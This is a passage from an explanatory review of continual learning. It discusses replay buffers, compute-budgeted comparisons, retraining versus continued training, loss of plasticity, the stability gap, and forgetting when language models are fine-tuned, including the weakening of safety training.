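Chaudhry and colleagues compared replay to A-GEM, a more efficient version of GEM that uses a single constraint for all old tasks. They divided 85 CIFAR-100 classes into 17 tasks, gave the models the task label at test time, and allowed one pass over the data. The table shows the average accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | 1 stored image per class | 3 | 5 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
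| A-GEM | 54.9% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| Replay with a ring buffer | 56.2% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| Replay with reservoir sampling | 53.1% | 59.7% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

Without a buffer, plain training reached 40.6% accuracy and EWC 41.2%. Storing one image per class in a ring buffer raised accuracy by about 15 points. Reservoir sampling did better than the ring buffer once each class had several images. Training with replay took 116 seconds, which was longer than plain training (87) but shorter than EWC (159) and A-GEM (230).

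Joint training scored 68.3%, slightly below the best result with 13 images per class. In single-pass learning, a learner with a buffer can outperform joint training because it gets extra training on its stored images, so this result doesn't show that 13 images can replace 500. On photographs of birds, replay with ten images per class scored 76.5%, compared with 65.6% for joint training.

To find out why a tiny buffer doesn't ruin the model, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and stored one image of each digit. Accuracy on this first task was 85%. Further training on the ten stored images alone reduced it to about 40%, the overfitting Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected. The next task used the same digits at a different angle. At every angle tested, training on the new task and the ten images together preserved accuracy on the first task better than training on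 the new task alone. The network again memorised the ten images, but the new data kept it from fitting them in ways that failed on other digits. This protection depends on the tasks being related. When the new digits were nearly upside down, so that a 2 could look like a 5, training on them together with the ten images left accuracy on the first task at 30%, lower than the 40% from training on the ten images alone.

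Small buffers also limit forgetting in other settings. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) trained game-playing agents on 900 million frames and found only slightly more forgetting with a buffer of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million. *Neural Succession* (2026) retrained networks on 20 pairs of successive tasks with buffers of up to 1,000 examples. Forgetting fell with buffer size in every pair, and all 20 met the study's 10% criterion with at most 325 examples (median 100).

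### Training on the buffer alone

GDumb (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) relies entirely on the buffer. It stores examples as they arrive and keeps the classes balanced. When a new class appears and the buffer is full, it deletes random images from the class that has the most. It does no training during the stream and, when someone asks for predictions, trains a new network from scratch on the stored images.

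On Split CIFAR-10, with one pass over the stream and 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy using only the stored images, which were 2% of the training set. The specialised methods trained on all the images, and the best of them reached 49.3%. Ordinary replay reached 41.3% and GEM 17.5%.

GDumb did not outperform other methods in every test. On CIFAR-100 with up to 2,000 stored images, its performance relative to BiC, which corrects the output layer's bias towards new classes, depended on how the classes arrived. When they came in 20 equal tasks, GDumb averaged 45.2% over the sequence and BiC 63.8%. When the network started with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4% and BiC 47.1%. In the test with 17 labelled tasks and 13 images per class, GDumb scored 60.3%, about 8 points below replay, so the networks trained with replay had evidently gained something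 from the images they didn't store.

GDumb's advantage also depends on how long it trains. In a supplementary test with 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania measured its accuracy at 28.4% after 8 passes over the buffer, 43.9% after 128 and 47.5% after 512. The rival methods had to learn from the stream in one pass, and the best of them reached 40.0% with the same number of stored images. But 128 passes over 500 images is 64,000 image presentations, not much more than the 50,000 in one pass over the stream. Extra training therefore explains only part of the result, although GDumb used a different network from its rivals in this test.

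On benchmarks where GDumb outperforms a replay method, the replay method's score is no evidence that its weights preserved anything, so a fair report needs to include GDumb's score with the same buffer as a baseline. Specialised methods can still be useful when there is no buffer, since GDumb then has nothing to train on.

### From 4% of the images to all of them

Class-incremental studies commonly store 20 images per class, about 4% of CIFAR-100. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) increased this in steps to the full 500, arguing that computation now costs far more than storage. They trained a network from random weights on ten tasks of ten classes each. Among the methods they compared, WA rescales the output layer after each task to correct its bias towards new classes, and FOSTER temporarily enlarges the network. Their own method, Weight Space Consolidation, adds two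 operations on the weights to ordinary replay.

| Stored images per class | Replay | WA | FOSTER | Weight Space Consolidation | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 42.1% | 26.4% | 29.8% | – |
| 20 (4%) | 48.6% | 61.3% | 66.2% | 52.2% | 46.2% |
| 80 (16%) | 63.8% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.9% | – |
| 200 (40%) | 71.6% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| 400 (80%) | 75.7% | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
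| 500 (100%) | 77.0% | 74.1% | 78.1% | 78.2% | – |

The paper describes these scores as accuracy after the final task, but they are probably averages of the accuracies after each task. Replay with an empty buffer scores 26.1%, whereas a model that recognised only the last ten classes could score at most 10% after the final task. If the scores are averages, they overstate every method's accuracy after all ten tasks, though they still allow comparisons between buffer sizes.

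Plain replay scores 50.9 points higher when it keeps all the old images than when it keeps none. The first 20 images per class account for 22.6 of those points, the next 60 for 15.1, and the last 100 for only 1.3. If a data owner released 16% of the images (80 per class), replay could therefore recover about three quarters of the loss in this test. Returns diminish similarly on ImageNet-100, where replay scores 50.5% with 20 images per class, 73.8% with 200 and 81.1% with 600.

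The advantage of complicated methods shrinks as the buffer grows. WA leads replay by 12.7 points with 20 images per class, matches it at 200, and falls behind after that. FOSTER stays ahead but takes four to five times as long to train. How the learner chooses images also matters less. Switching from the default random selection to reservoir sampling improved replay by 0.7 points with 20 images per class and by 0.1 with 200.

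A bigger buffer also means more training. If every epoch covers all new and stored images, one epoch on each of the ten tasks adds up to 59,000 images with 20 stored per class, 140,000 with 200 and 275,000 with 500. Replay with a full buffer of 500 per class therefore requires almost five times as much training as the usual 20.

The last column compares continuing to train from the old weights with training a new network on the same data. Continuing works better with up to 40% of the images, because the old weights hold information that the buffer lacks. With 80%, the new network scores 3.2 points higher.

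### Does a full buffer make the network worse at learning?

Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on each new task fell as the buffer grew, and concluded that the main problem shifts from stability to plasticity. Their explanation concerns the average gradient at the start of a task,

g = λ g_new + (1 − λ) g_past

where λ is the share of new images in the training data. On the tenth task, λ is 74% with 20 stored images per class but only 10% with all of them. They argue that the data then resemble those of the previous task so closely that the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. Since the network already fits the old images, the combined gradient is short and the weights hardly move.

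Shorter steps don't necessarily reduce learning. With a full buffer, an epoch on the tenth task has ten times as many steps as an epoch on the new images alone, so the network still trains on every new image once per epoch. The two gradients are also unlikely to agree so closely, because training on an image of a cow raises the score for cow, while training on an image of a cat lowers it. Cho and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that old and new gradients conflict.

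New-task accuracy may also fall because the network has more classes to confuse. A network with no buffer labels nearly everything as a new class, so it rarely mistakes a cow from the new task for a cat from an old one. Once it can still recognize cats, it can make that mistake. If all classes compete during the test, as they usually do in class-incremental learning, even a network with perfect plasticity would lose some accuracy on new tasks as it retained more old ones.

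There is better evidence that continued training does some harm. When every old image was available, a network whose weights were reset before each task reached a lower training loss than one trained continually. Both networks trained on the same mixture of old and new images, so the difference must come from the starting weights. The 3.2-point advantage of retraining with 80% of the images also suggests that continued training does some harm.

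Weight Space Consolidation is meant to repair this damage. A quarter of the way through training on a new task, it ranks the weights by the size and consistency of their recent gradients. It leaves the top 20% alone and moves the rest halfway back to their values at the start of the task. For the rest of training, it keeps a running average of the weights and uses that average as the final model.

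| Method | 200 stored images per class | 500 stored images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 71.6% | 77.0% |
| Replay with resets | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Replay with averaging | 72.3% | 77.9% |
| Replay with both | 73.6% | 78.3% |

The method works, but its success is only weak evidence that lost plasticity is the main problem and that the resets fix it. The resets don't help on their own, as they should if this explanation were right. They also move weights towards the old solution rather than towards new random values. Three alternatives that introduce new random weights scored between 75.1% and 76.5% with 500 images per class, again no better than plain replay. Most of the gain with a full buffer comes from averaging, which often improves networks trained on a single task as well.

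Studies disagree about whether more replay hurts new learning. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) trained a controller for three simulated robots in turn and found that a moderate amount of replay gave the best balance between retention and new learning, while a large amount made it harder to learn to control the later robots. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more replay improved both at every model size.

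Cho and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B on the eight language tasks of TRACE. The average score was 0.35 without replay, 0.33 when replaying 20% of the old data, 0.40 with 40%, and 0.38 with either 60% or 80%. Their own method scored 0.38, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.45 at the same four buffer sizes, and took 16% to 20% longer than replay. These results are too erratic to show how buffer size affects plasticity. When the task was classifying statements about monetary policy, for example, replaying 20% of the data cut the score from 0.25 to 0.01. Ning and colleagues found a much clearer benefit on TRACE from replaying only 2% with the larger Gemma-2 9B.

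### The same computing budget for every method

If storage is unlimited, a fair comparison gives every method the same amount of computation. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) gave every method access to all past images but a fixed amount of training. They started with a network trained on ImageNet-1K and added 1.2 million images of 1,000 new classes in 20 stages. At each stage, the baseline could train on 600,000 images, which was about half of the stored images at the first stage and a quarter at the last. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer training steps. Distillation, which also has to run the old model, got 267 steps instead of 400, and elaborate ways of choosing images got 200.

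No method consistently beat a baseline that sampled images at random with equal numbers from each class. Elaborate selection methods did significantly worse than uniform sampling, and models trained on new images alone forgot the original classes. The best distillation method trailed the baseline by about a point on the ImageNet sequences and by 9.3 points on photographs of landmarks. The gap on landmarks grew to 11.4 points with less computation and shrank to 3.9 with four times the original amount.

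This is good evidence against adding distillation to replay when old images are plentiful and computation is scarce. It doesn't apply to a learner without old images, for which distillation may be one of the few ways to protect old abilities.

### Continuing from the old model or starting again

An organisation that has kept all its data can either update its current model or train a new one. *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025) compares these options on CIFAR-100, starting with a network trained on 70 classes and adding the other 30. All the old images remained available. Continuing to train the old network on all 100 classes, with no other changes, reached 65.3% accuracy and was no faster than training from scratch, which reached 65.9%.

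They then made four changes:

- They multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little random noise.
- They added a penalty that pulls the weights towards their original random values.
- They sampled the easiest 10% and hardest 10% of old images a tenth as often as the rest.
- They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, over a shorter period.

With all four, the continued model matched training from scratch in less than a fifth of the steps. That comparison favors the continued model, because the penalty also improves a new network. Against a new network with the same penalty, which reached 67.9%, the speed-up was 1.5 times with the normal learning-rate schedule, 2.6 times with a schedule half as long and 4.3 times with a schedule a quarter as long. A new network couldn't reach that accuracy on the half-length schedule, so part of the saving comes from reusing the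 old model.

The half-length schedule also gave speed-ups of between 2.2 and 3.1 times over plain retraining on four other image collections. The speed-up was smaller when more of the classes were new. With 30 old classes and 70 new ones, the half-length schedule was 2.3 times as fast as the improved new network, but the quarter-length schedule never reached that network's accuracy. None of these figures includes training the old model, which the organisation has already done. When the researchers started with 50 classes and added five at each of ten stages, the method matched retraining from scratch in fewer steps every time.

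Here, moving the weights towards a fresh start helped, unlike in the tests by Cho and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, training settings and kinds of reset, so a reset that helps in one setting may not help in another. Starting weights also matter less when the classes stay the same. When Verwimp and colleagues added customers' photographs to a shop's product images, continuing training was nearly as fast as their full method, though the final accuracy was considerably lower.

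### Pretraining and the ranking of methods

Pretraining can improve accuracy more than storing old images does. Replay with every CIFAR-100 image reached 77.0% from random weights, while the pretrained RanPAC reached 91.8% in tests by Li and colleagues without storing any images. Losing old images therefore reduces accuracy much less when a pretrained network already has suitable features.

Pretraining also changes which part of a network is worth updating. On the landmarks, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which takes less compute per step and so got three times as many steps. With ImageNet pretraining, last-layer training finished 23.7 points behind full training. With additional pretraining on a billion Instagram images, it finished 9.5 points behind, and on average it beat full training of the network pretrained only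 on ImageNet by 8.1 points.

Rankings among replay methods are even less stable. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* replays old examples through parts of the network that the current input doesn't use. On Split MNIST, it beat DER++, which combines replay with distillation, by 1.6 points with one pass over the data, but trailed it by 1.5 points with five passes per task. Its advantage over standard replay methods was greatest with small buffers and disappeared with large ones. On Split CIFAR-10, it trailed DER++ by two to three points.

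## Stability and plasticity when the past cannot be checked

Someone who updates a hospital's model without its old scans has to decide how strongly to protect its old abilities without being able to check the effect on them. Papers usually describe this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity, but more of one doesn't always mean less of the other. A model can do badly because the tasks conflict, because the state carried over from earlier training contains too little information to show how to satisfy both, or because the network has become worse at learning anything.

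### Where the trade-off comes from

The contradictory task from earlier, which has A's input but the target 0, creates a real conflict. Only the sum s = θ₁ + θ₂ matters, and the losses are ½(s − 2)² and ½s². For any s between 0 and 2,

√L_old + √L_new = √2

so lowering one loss raises the other. Joint training can only choose a point on this curve, so better memory of the old task would not help. The model needs an extra input that tells the two tasks apart, or someone has to decide which task matters more.

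Tasks A and B have no such conflict, since the weights (0, 2) solve both. With a diagonal penalty of strength λ, however, training on B ends at θ₁ = λ/(1 + λ) and θ₂ = 1, and the losses are

L_A = ½/(1 + λ)² and L_B = ½λ²/(1 + λ)²

These losses satisfy √L_A + √L_B = 1/√2, which is the same kind of curve on a smaller scale. The penalty creates this trade-off by discarding the off-diagonal entries, but anyone who varied λ and plotted the losses would see what looks like a real conflict between the tasks. Joint training would show that the tasks don't conflict, because it brings both losses to zero. However, it needs A's data, so a learner without past data can't make the comparison.

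A network's declining ability to learn is easier to detect than forgetting because the test requires no old data. One can train a copy of the current network and a freshly initialized network on the same new data and compare how well they learn.

### Choosing settings in the dark

Without old validation examples, the learner can't measure L_A, so it can't choose λ by the usual method of trying several values. Tuning λ on B alone would switch the protection off, because the loss on B is lowest at λ = 0.

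Most researchers avoid the problem by tuning in hindsight. According to *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024), the most common approach is to train through the whole sequence once for each candidate setting and keep the one with the best validation results at the end. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) objected that this breaks the rule of visiting each task only once and in order, which it argued should apply to validation data too. A deployed learner goes through its data stream only once, so it can't start over with a better λ.

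Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested how much tuning with hindsight improves published results. They tuned class-incremental methods on one sequence of tasks and evaluated them on another with the same settings. In more than 8,000 experiments, with and without pretrained models, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance. A small lead in published results may therefore come from tuning on the same tasks used for evaluation, which a real learner could not do.

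*A continual learning survey* (2019) proposes one way to choose settings without old data, using only the new task. The learner first fine-tunes a copy of the model without protection, to find a good learning rate and see how well the new task can be learned. It then trains with protection, weakening it in steps until accuracy on the new task's validation data reaches a chosen threshold. In the two-weight example, suppose the learner starts with λ = 16, halves it each time, and accepts a loss of up to 0.1 on B. It stops at λ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.056 on B and 0.222 on A. The method protects A as much as the limit on B's loss allows, regardless of how much protection A needs.

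The learner can also tune on the first task and keep those settings. This takes few resources, but during the first task there is no earlier learning for an importance penalty to protect, so the learner would have to divide that task in two to tune λ. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a protocol that sets aside one part of the stream for tuning and uses the rest for training and evaluation. The learner has to keep the tuning part long enough to go through it several times, and later tasks have to resemble it. Methods that tune on a buffer or on earlier tasks' validation sets need real old examples, so those examples count as part of the carried state even if the model never trains on them.

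A learner that keeps a frozen copy of the old model can at least measure how much its outputs have changed. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that every measure of forgetting depends on the inputs chosen for the test, and that behaviour can change while task performance stays the same. In the two-weight model, comparing outputs on B's input shows a change from 1 to 0, as B requires, but doesn't reveal that the output on A has also fallen.

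### Networks that gradually stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained one network on thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 training images. They tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting couldn't lower its score, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

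On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. By the 2,000th task it did at best slightly better than a linear classifier, which has no inner layers, and with some step sizes it did worse. This decline is called loss of plasticity.

Keeping the old data doesn't prevent it. In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time while continuing to train on all the earlier classes. At first it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated ant-like robot also lost its ability to learn on a task that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. (The robot's own behaviour determines what data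 it gets, so its training data did change.)

As the networks declined, many of their units became dormant (almost never active). The remaining units became more alike, and in the robot's network the weights kept growing. The rectified unit from earlier, with output max(0, x − θ), shows how dormancy can be permanent. If training pushes θ above every input that arrives later, the output is always zero, and so is the gradient for θ. More training on those inputs can't revive the unit. The two-weight model has no such units, so it doesn't lose plasticity this way.

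Language models lose plasticity too, but much more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting their vocabulary tables. Each model cycled repeatedly through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of one before moving to the next. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

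The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh. All eight eventually declined. The researchers estimated when the decline starts as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T counts tasks of 5 billion tokens and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a start after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the largest model tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it, which is very different from a network that ends up no better than a linear classifier.

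The three smallest models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also got worse at learning, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The cause of the decline remains unclear. In one model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, even though learning kept getting worse. In a model with 106 million weights, learning deteriorated while the average size of the weights fell.

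### Restoring the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. After each gradient step, it does the following in every layer:

1. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It sets aside recently replaced units, which need time to become useful.
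3. When a replacement is due, it gives the remaining unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

The zero weights keep the new unit from affecting the network's output until training changes them. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, replacing about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights alone also worked well on the ImageNet tasks, where accuracy kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues chose each remedy's settings by its average accuracy over those same 5,000 tasks, so a learner whose settings must be chosen in advance might do less well. This selection doesn't explain the loss of plasticity, which appeared across a wide range of settings.

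Neither image experiment shows what continual backpropagation does to old abilities once their data are gone. The researchers never tested the ImageNet network on old pairs, and they kept training the CIFAR-100 network on old classes. There is reason to expect damage, because the running average that measures a unit's usefulness keeps 99% of its previous value at each step. After 1,000 steps, the unit's earlier activity makes up less than 0.005% of the average. A unit that matters only for an old task would then look useless, and the method could erase it.

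The same concern applies to FIRE, which Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, designed for learners that still have their old data. Before each new dataset arrives, it replaces every weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other:

W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−½)

For example, a layer that multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.1 becomes a layer that passes both on unchanged. The next task can now use the second input, which the layer had almost removed. The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. The method outperformed plain training and standard resets on images, language and simulated control. Han and colleagues measure stability by how far the weights move, regardless of which weights old tasks depend on. In the example, the layer's response to the second input becomes ten times as strong. If this harms an old task, a learner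 without the old data can't correct it by training on them again.

In a third approach, *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) gave small transformers the last 100 examples and their answers as part of each input. On a regression problem with 1,000 successive tasks, an ordinary network lost plasticity quickly, while the transformer kept improving. Other kinds of network learned nothing useful from the stored examples on this problem. A transformer with about 70,000 weights also improved over 7,000 permuted versions of MNIST, while an ordinary network with 8 million weights got worse.

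Although the paper calls this replay, it does little to preserve old tasks. Each regression task had 10,000 examples, so after the first 100 examples of a new task, the buffer held nothing from earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the transformer learns a general procedure for working out the current task from the examples it is given. Its weights would then need to change little between tasks. They didn't compare the method with other remedies. The language models that lost plasticity were also transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't prevent the loss.

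Protecting old tasks can make a network slower to learn. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) gave networks ten examples of tasks they hadn't yet learned and measured how well they adapted. On sequences of 20 tasks, networks trained with EWC got steadily worse at this, while networks trained with replay or no protection improved slightly. Accuracy after full training on the current task, the usual measure of plasticity, was almost the same for every method, so it didn't show this difference. As with the projection methods that run out of free directions, EWC's decline may come from the constraint it imposes rather than from damage to the network.

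### The drop at the start of a new task

A network's accuracy on old tasks can fall sharply during training, even when the method preserves those tasks well by the end. *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) found this temporary drop by testing a network after every training step instead of once per task, and named the drop the stability gap.

In one experiment, a network trained with replay learned 100 classes of photographs divided into 20 tasks. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all tasks. But the lowest accuracy on each earlier task, measured at every step after the network had learned it, averaged 0.5%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Testing only every 1,000 steps raised that figure to 3.6% because it missed some of the lowest points. The same temporary drop in accuracy occurred with GEM, EWC, synaptic intelligence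 and Learning without Forgetting. The drop was larger when successive tasks were less alike.

Their explanation works in the two-weight example, even though A and B don't conflict. As with GEM, A's example has no effect on the first step from (1, 1), so θ₁ falls. Replay counteracts this only once A's loss has risen enough, mainly by raising θ₂. With small steps and equal weight on the two examples, the output on A drops from 2 to about 1.73 before it returns to 2. Projection avoids the drop here because it raises θ₂ from the start.

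Having all the old data doesn't remove the gap either. In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Harun and Kanan (2023) started with a network trained on ImageNet-1K and added 365 scene classes in five batches, with every old image available for replay. They suspected that the new classes' random output weights caused large errors at first, and that too much of the network was free to change. Their method therefore starts each new class's output weights at the average features of its images, softens the training targets, freezes the output weights of old classes, and limits changes in the inner layers to low-rank updates.

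The gap is the average shortfall in old-class accuracy during training, relative to a jointly trained network. The combined method reduced it from 2.8% to 0.6%. Final accuracy on all classes rose from 67.7% to 70.3%, compared with 70.7% for joint training. Low-rank updates alone reduced the gap to 1.8%, the largest reduction from any single change.

The gap is harmless if the old version of the model stays in use until training finishes. A robot that learns while it works may not be able to wait. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data could cause such drops deliberately. A learner without old test examples can't tell when recovery is complete, so it might stop training while an old ability is still at its lowest.

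### Skills that return after a few examples

Poor accuracy on an old task can mean that the network has lost the relevant knowledge, or that it still has it but no longer uses it. Inamdar and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by giving each network a few examples of an old task before testing it again. They used sequences of 5 to 20 tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-100.

Without any examples, networks trained with no protection against forgetting often performed close to chance on old tasks. After five examples, they recovered most of their earlier accuracy and came close to networks that had replayed old data throughout training. Five examples helped much less on tasks the networks had never learned. The examples must therefore have restored something retained from earlier training, since simply teaching the task afresh would have helped about as much on unfamiliar tasks.

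This agrees with several studies brought together in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* They found that the inner layers often preserve information about old tasks and that most of the interference occurs near the output, so retraining the output layer can quickly recover the old task. For example, if a classifier mistakes cats for cows only because its new-class scores are too high, a few images of cats are enough to correct it.

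Forgetting is less serious when an old task returns with a few labelled examples, because the model can relearn it almost at once. Someone allowed to keep five examples could save them for that moment instead of replaying them during training. But the researchers adapted each network to one old task at a time, which requires knowing which task has returned and doesn't produce a single model that handles all of them. If the hospital has no old examples and the next patient needs a correct answer immediately, knowledge that the model retains but can't use doesn't help. The privacy problem described earlier also remains, even if the model seems to have forgotten its old data.

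### Keeping the past or tracking the present

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed question whether a learner should try to retain everything. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their company Oak Lab, they argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents of similar complexity. Whatever an agent learns is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in now. On this view, a learner should track its surroundings, which includes giving up what no longer applies.

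In the earlier model with a single weight, the successive targets were 0, 3 and 6. If they come from three groups of patients who will all return equally often, the best output is the average, 3, which has a mean loss of 3, compared with 7.5 for an output of 6. But if they track one quantity that is rising over time and the next target is 9, an output of 6 has a loss of 4.5 and an output of 3 has a loss of 18. The three targets are consistent with both cases, so choosing the output requires knowing what the model will face next. A learner without old data can't hedge by going back to the old groups' data later.

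Javed illustrates useful change with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a skill that had worked for decades. In other cases, old knowledge is worth keeping, as when a robot that has learned to avoid stairs should still avoid them after a year in a flat. Retention can also help new learning. The essay on the real problems of the field argues that a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and that current language models are weakest at this cumulative learning.

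Sutton thinks a learner that tracks should still keep useful knowledge. In the interview he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The learner would adjust a separate step size for each weight from experience, so that most weights barely moved on a new example. It would also keep generating new random units and use training to find the useful ones, as continual backpropagation does. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, includes the same learned step sizes in Sutton's wider plan for an intelligent agent.

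Separate step sizes can't repair the two-weight model once it has reached (1, 1). B's gradient for θ₂ is zero, so no step size will move θ₂, and a smaller step size for θ₁ protects A only by slowing progress on B. But if earlier tasks had led the learner to set θ₁'s step size to zero, training on A would have raised only θ₂ and ended at (0, 2), which also solves B. The proposal could work if earlier tasks reveal which weights later tasks will need to change.

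Other evidence gives the optimistic view some support. Importance penalties, which work in a similar way, do reduce forgetting, and many skills that seem lost return after a few examples. The essay adds that large pretrained models forget less than small ones, since otherwise developers couldn't train language models in several stages on very different data. That argument is weaker for people without the original data, because developers can test old abilities and mix old data back in. Without replay, the models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned became much worse at following instructions.

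No experiment described so far tests the whole cure. Sutton said that Oak Lab hoped to combine the two parts over the next couple of years, and the existing results for continual backpropagation concern new learning. The lower bounds of Chen and colleagues show that a cure for every sequence of tasks is impossible with fixed memory. The big world hypothesis leads to much the same conclusion, since an agent smaller than its world must leave something out. So "curable" can mean at most that a learner stops losing things it had room to keep.

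Sutton, Dohare and colleagues, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, describe replay buffers as an admission that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. If using step sizes to protect knowledge succeeds, learners would depend much less on stored data. But Javed says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than add the method to an existing one, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge they protect.

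## Language models whose training data are not available

Most people who adapt a language model couldn't train one from scratch, so they download the weights of a finished model and continue training from there. Korte and colleagues note that developers rarely publish the pretraining text behind a released model. These users therefore lack past data in practice, not just as a rule of an experiment. The first task in their sequence is everything the model learned before its release, and they never had the data for it.

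Such a model goes through three kinds of training. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning trains it on selected inputs and the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

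Users still have their own data. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on heart reports in March and lung reports in June can replay the heart reports in June, but not the pretraining text or the developer's examples of requests the model should decline. It also has no complete list of the model's abilities to check afterwards.

### What developers can do with the old data

A developer can mix the old text into the new training data. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text while replaying a small amount of the original. They also raised the learning rate again, because pretraining normally ends with a very low one. The models learned from the new text with almost no loss of performance on the old text.

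The amount of replay needed depends on how much the new text differs from the old. Korte and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues needed more replay when moving from a mostly English collection to German web pages than when moving to another English collection. Ibrahim and colleagues' method matched full retraining when the new text arrived as a mixture of domains, but worked poorly when the model was trained on one domain at a time.

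For a developer, the main drawback of replay is that it uses computation that could go to new text. If 10% of a 100-billion-token budget goes to replay, 90 billion tokens remain for new text. Replay also helps in post-training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model, lost some of its abilities during reinforcement learning from human ratings, and its developers reduced this problem by mixing in gradients from pretraining data. Someone who has only the weights must use substitutes for the original data, such as text generated by the old model.

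### What fine-tuning erases

In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a series of instruction tasks and found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse. The larger models in this range lost more. The TRACE benchmark showed that training on new tasks one after another also weakens instruction following and the effects of safety training.

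More recent models also lose abilities when they are trained on new tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, successively on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The model's average accuracy on eleven general tests fell from 59.5% to 44.9%. Shi and colleagues' language models also became much worse at following instructions.

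There is less evidence on safety behaviour. The general tests in the experiments below cover subjects such as common sense, mathematics, programming and reading charts, but none measures whether the model still declines dangerous requests, so a good average on them is not evidence that safety training survived. Safety behaviour is also hard to restore without the developer's data. Public web text can partly replace a pretraining corpus, but a user can only guess at the developer's many decisions about which requests to decline and how.

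Some of this forgetting is recoverable. One study in the survey by Hou and colleagues found that part of the measured loss is "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the old task. For example, a model trained to answer in one word may still be able to explain a proof. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this kind of loss. As with the image classifiers that recovered after five examples, the user must notice the problem and have examples of the old behaviour to fix it. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests can do harm before anyone retrains it, even if retraining would be quick.

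### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning usually trains on answers that someone else wrote, many of which the model would have been unlikely to produce. On-policy training uses the current model's own outputs, and reinforcement learning is the most common form. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used a language model with 3 billion weights to compare the two on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

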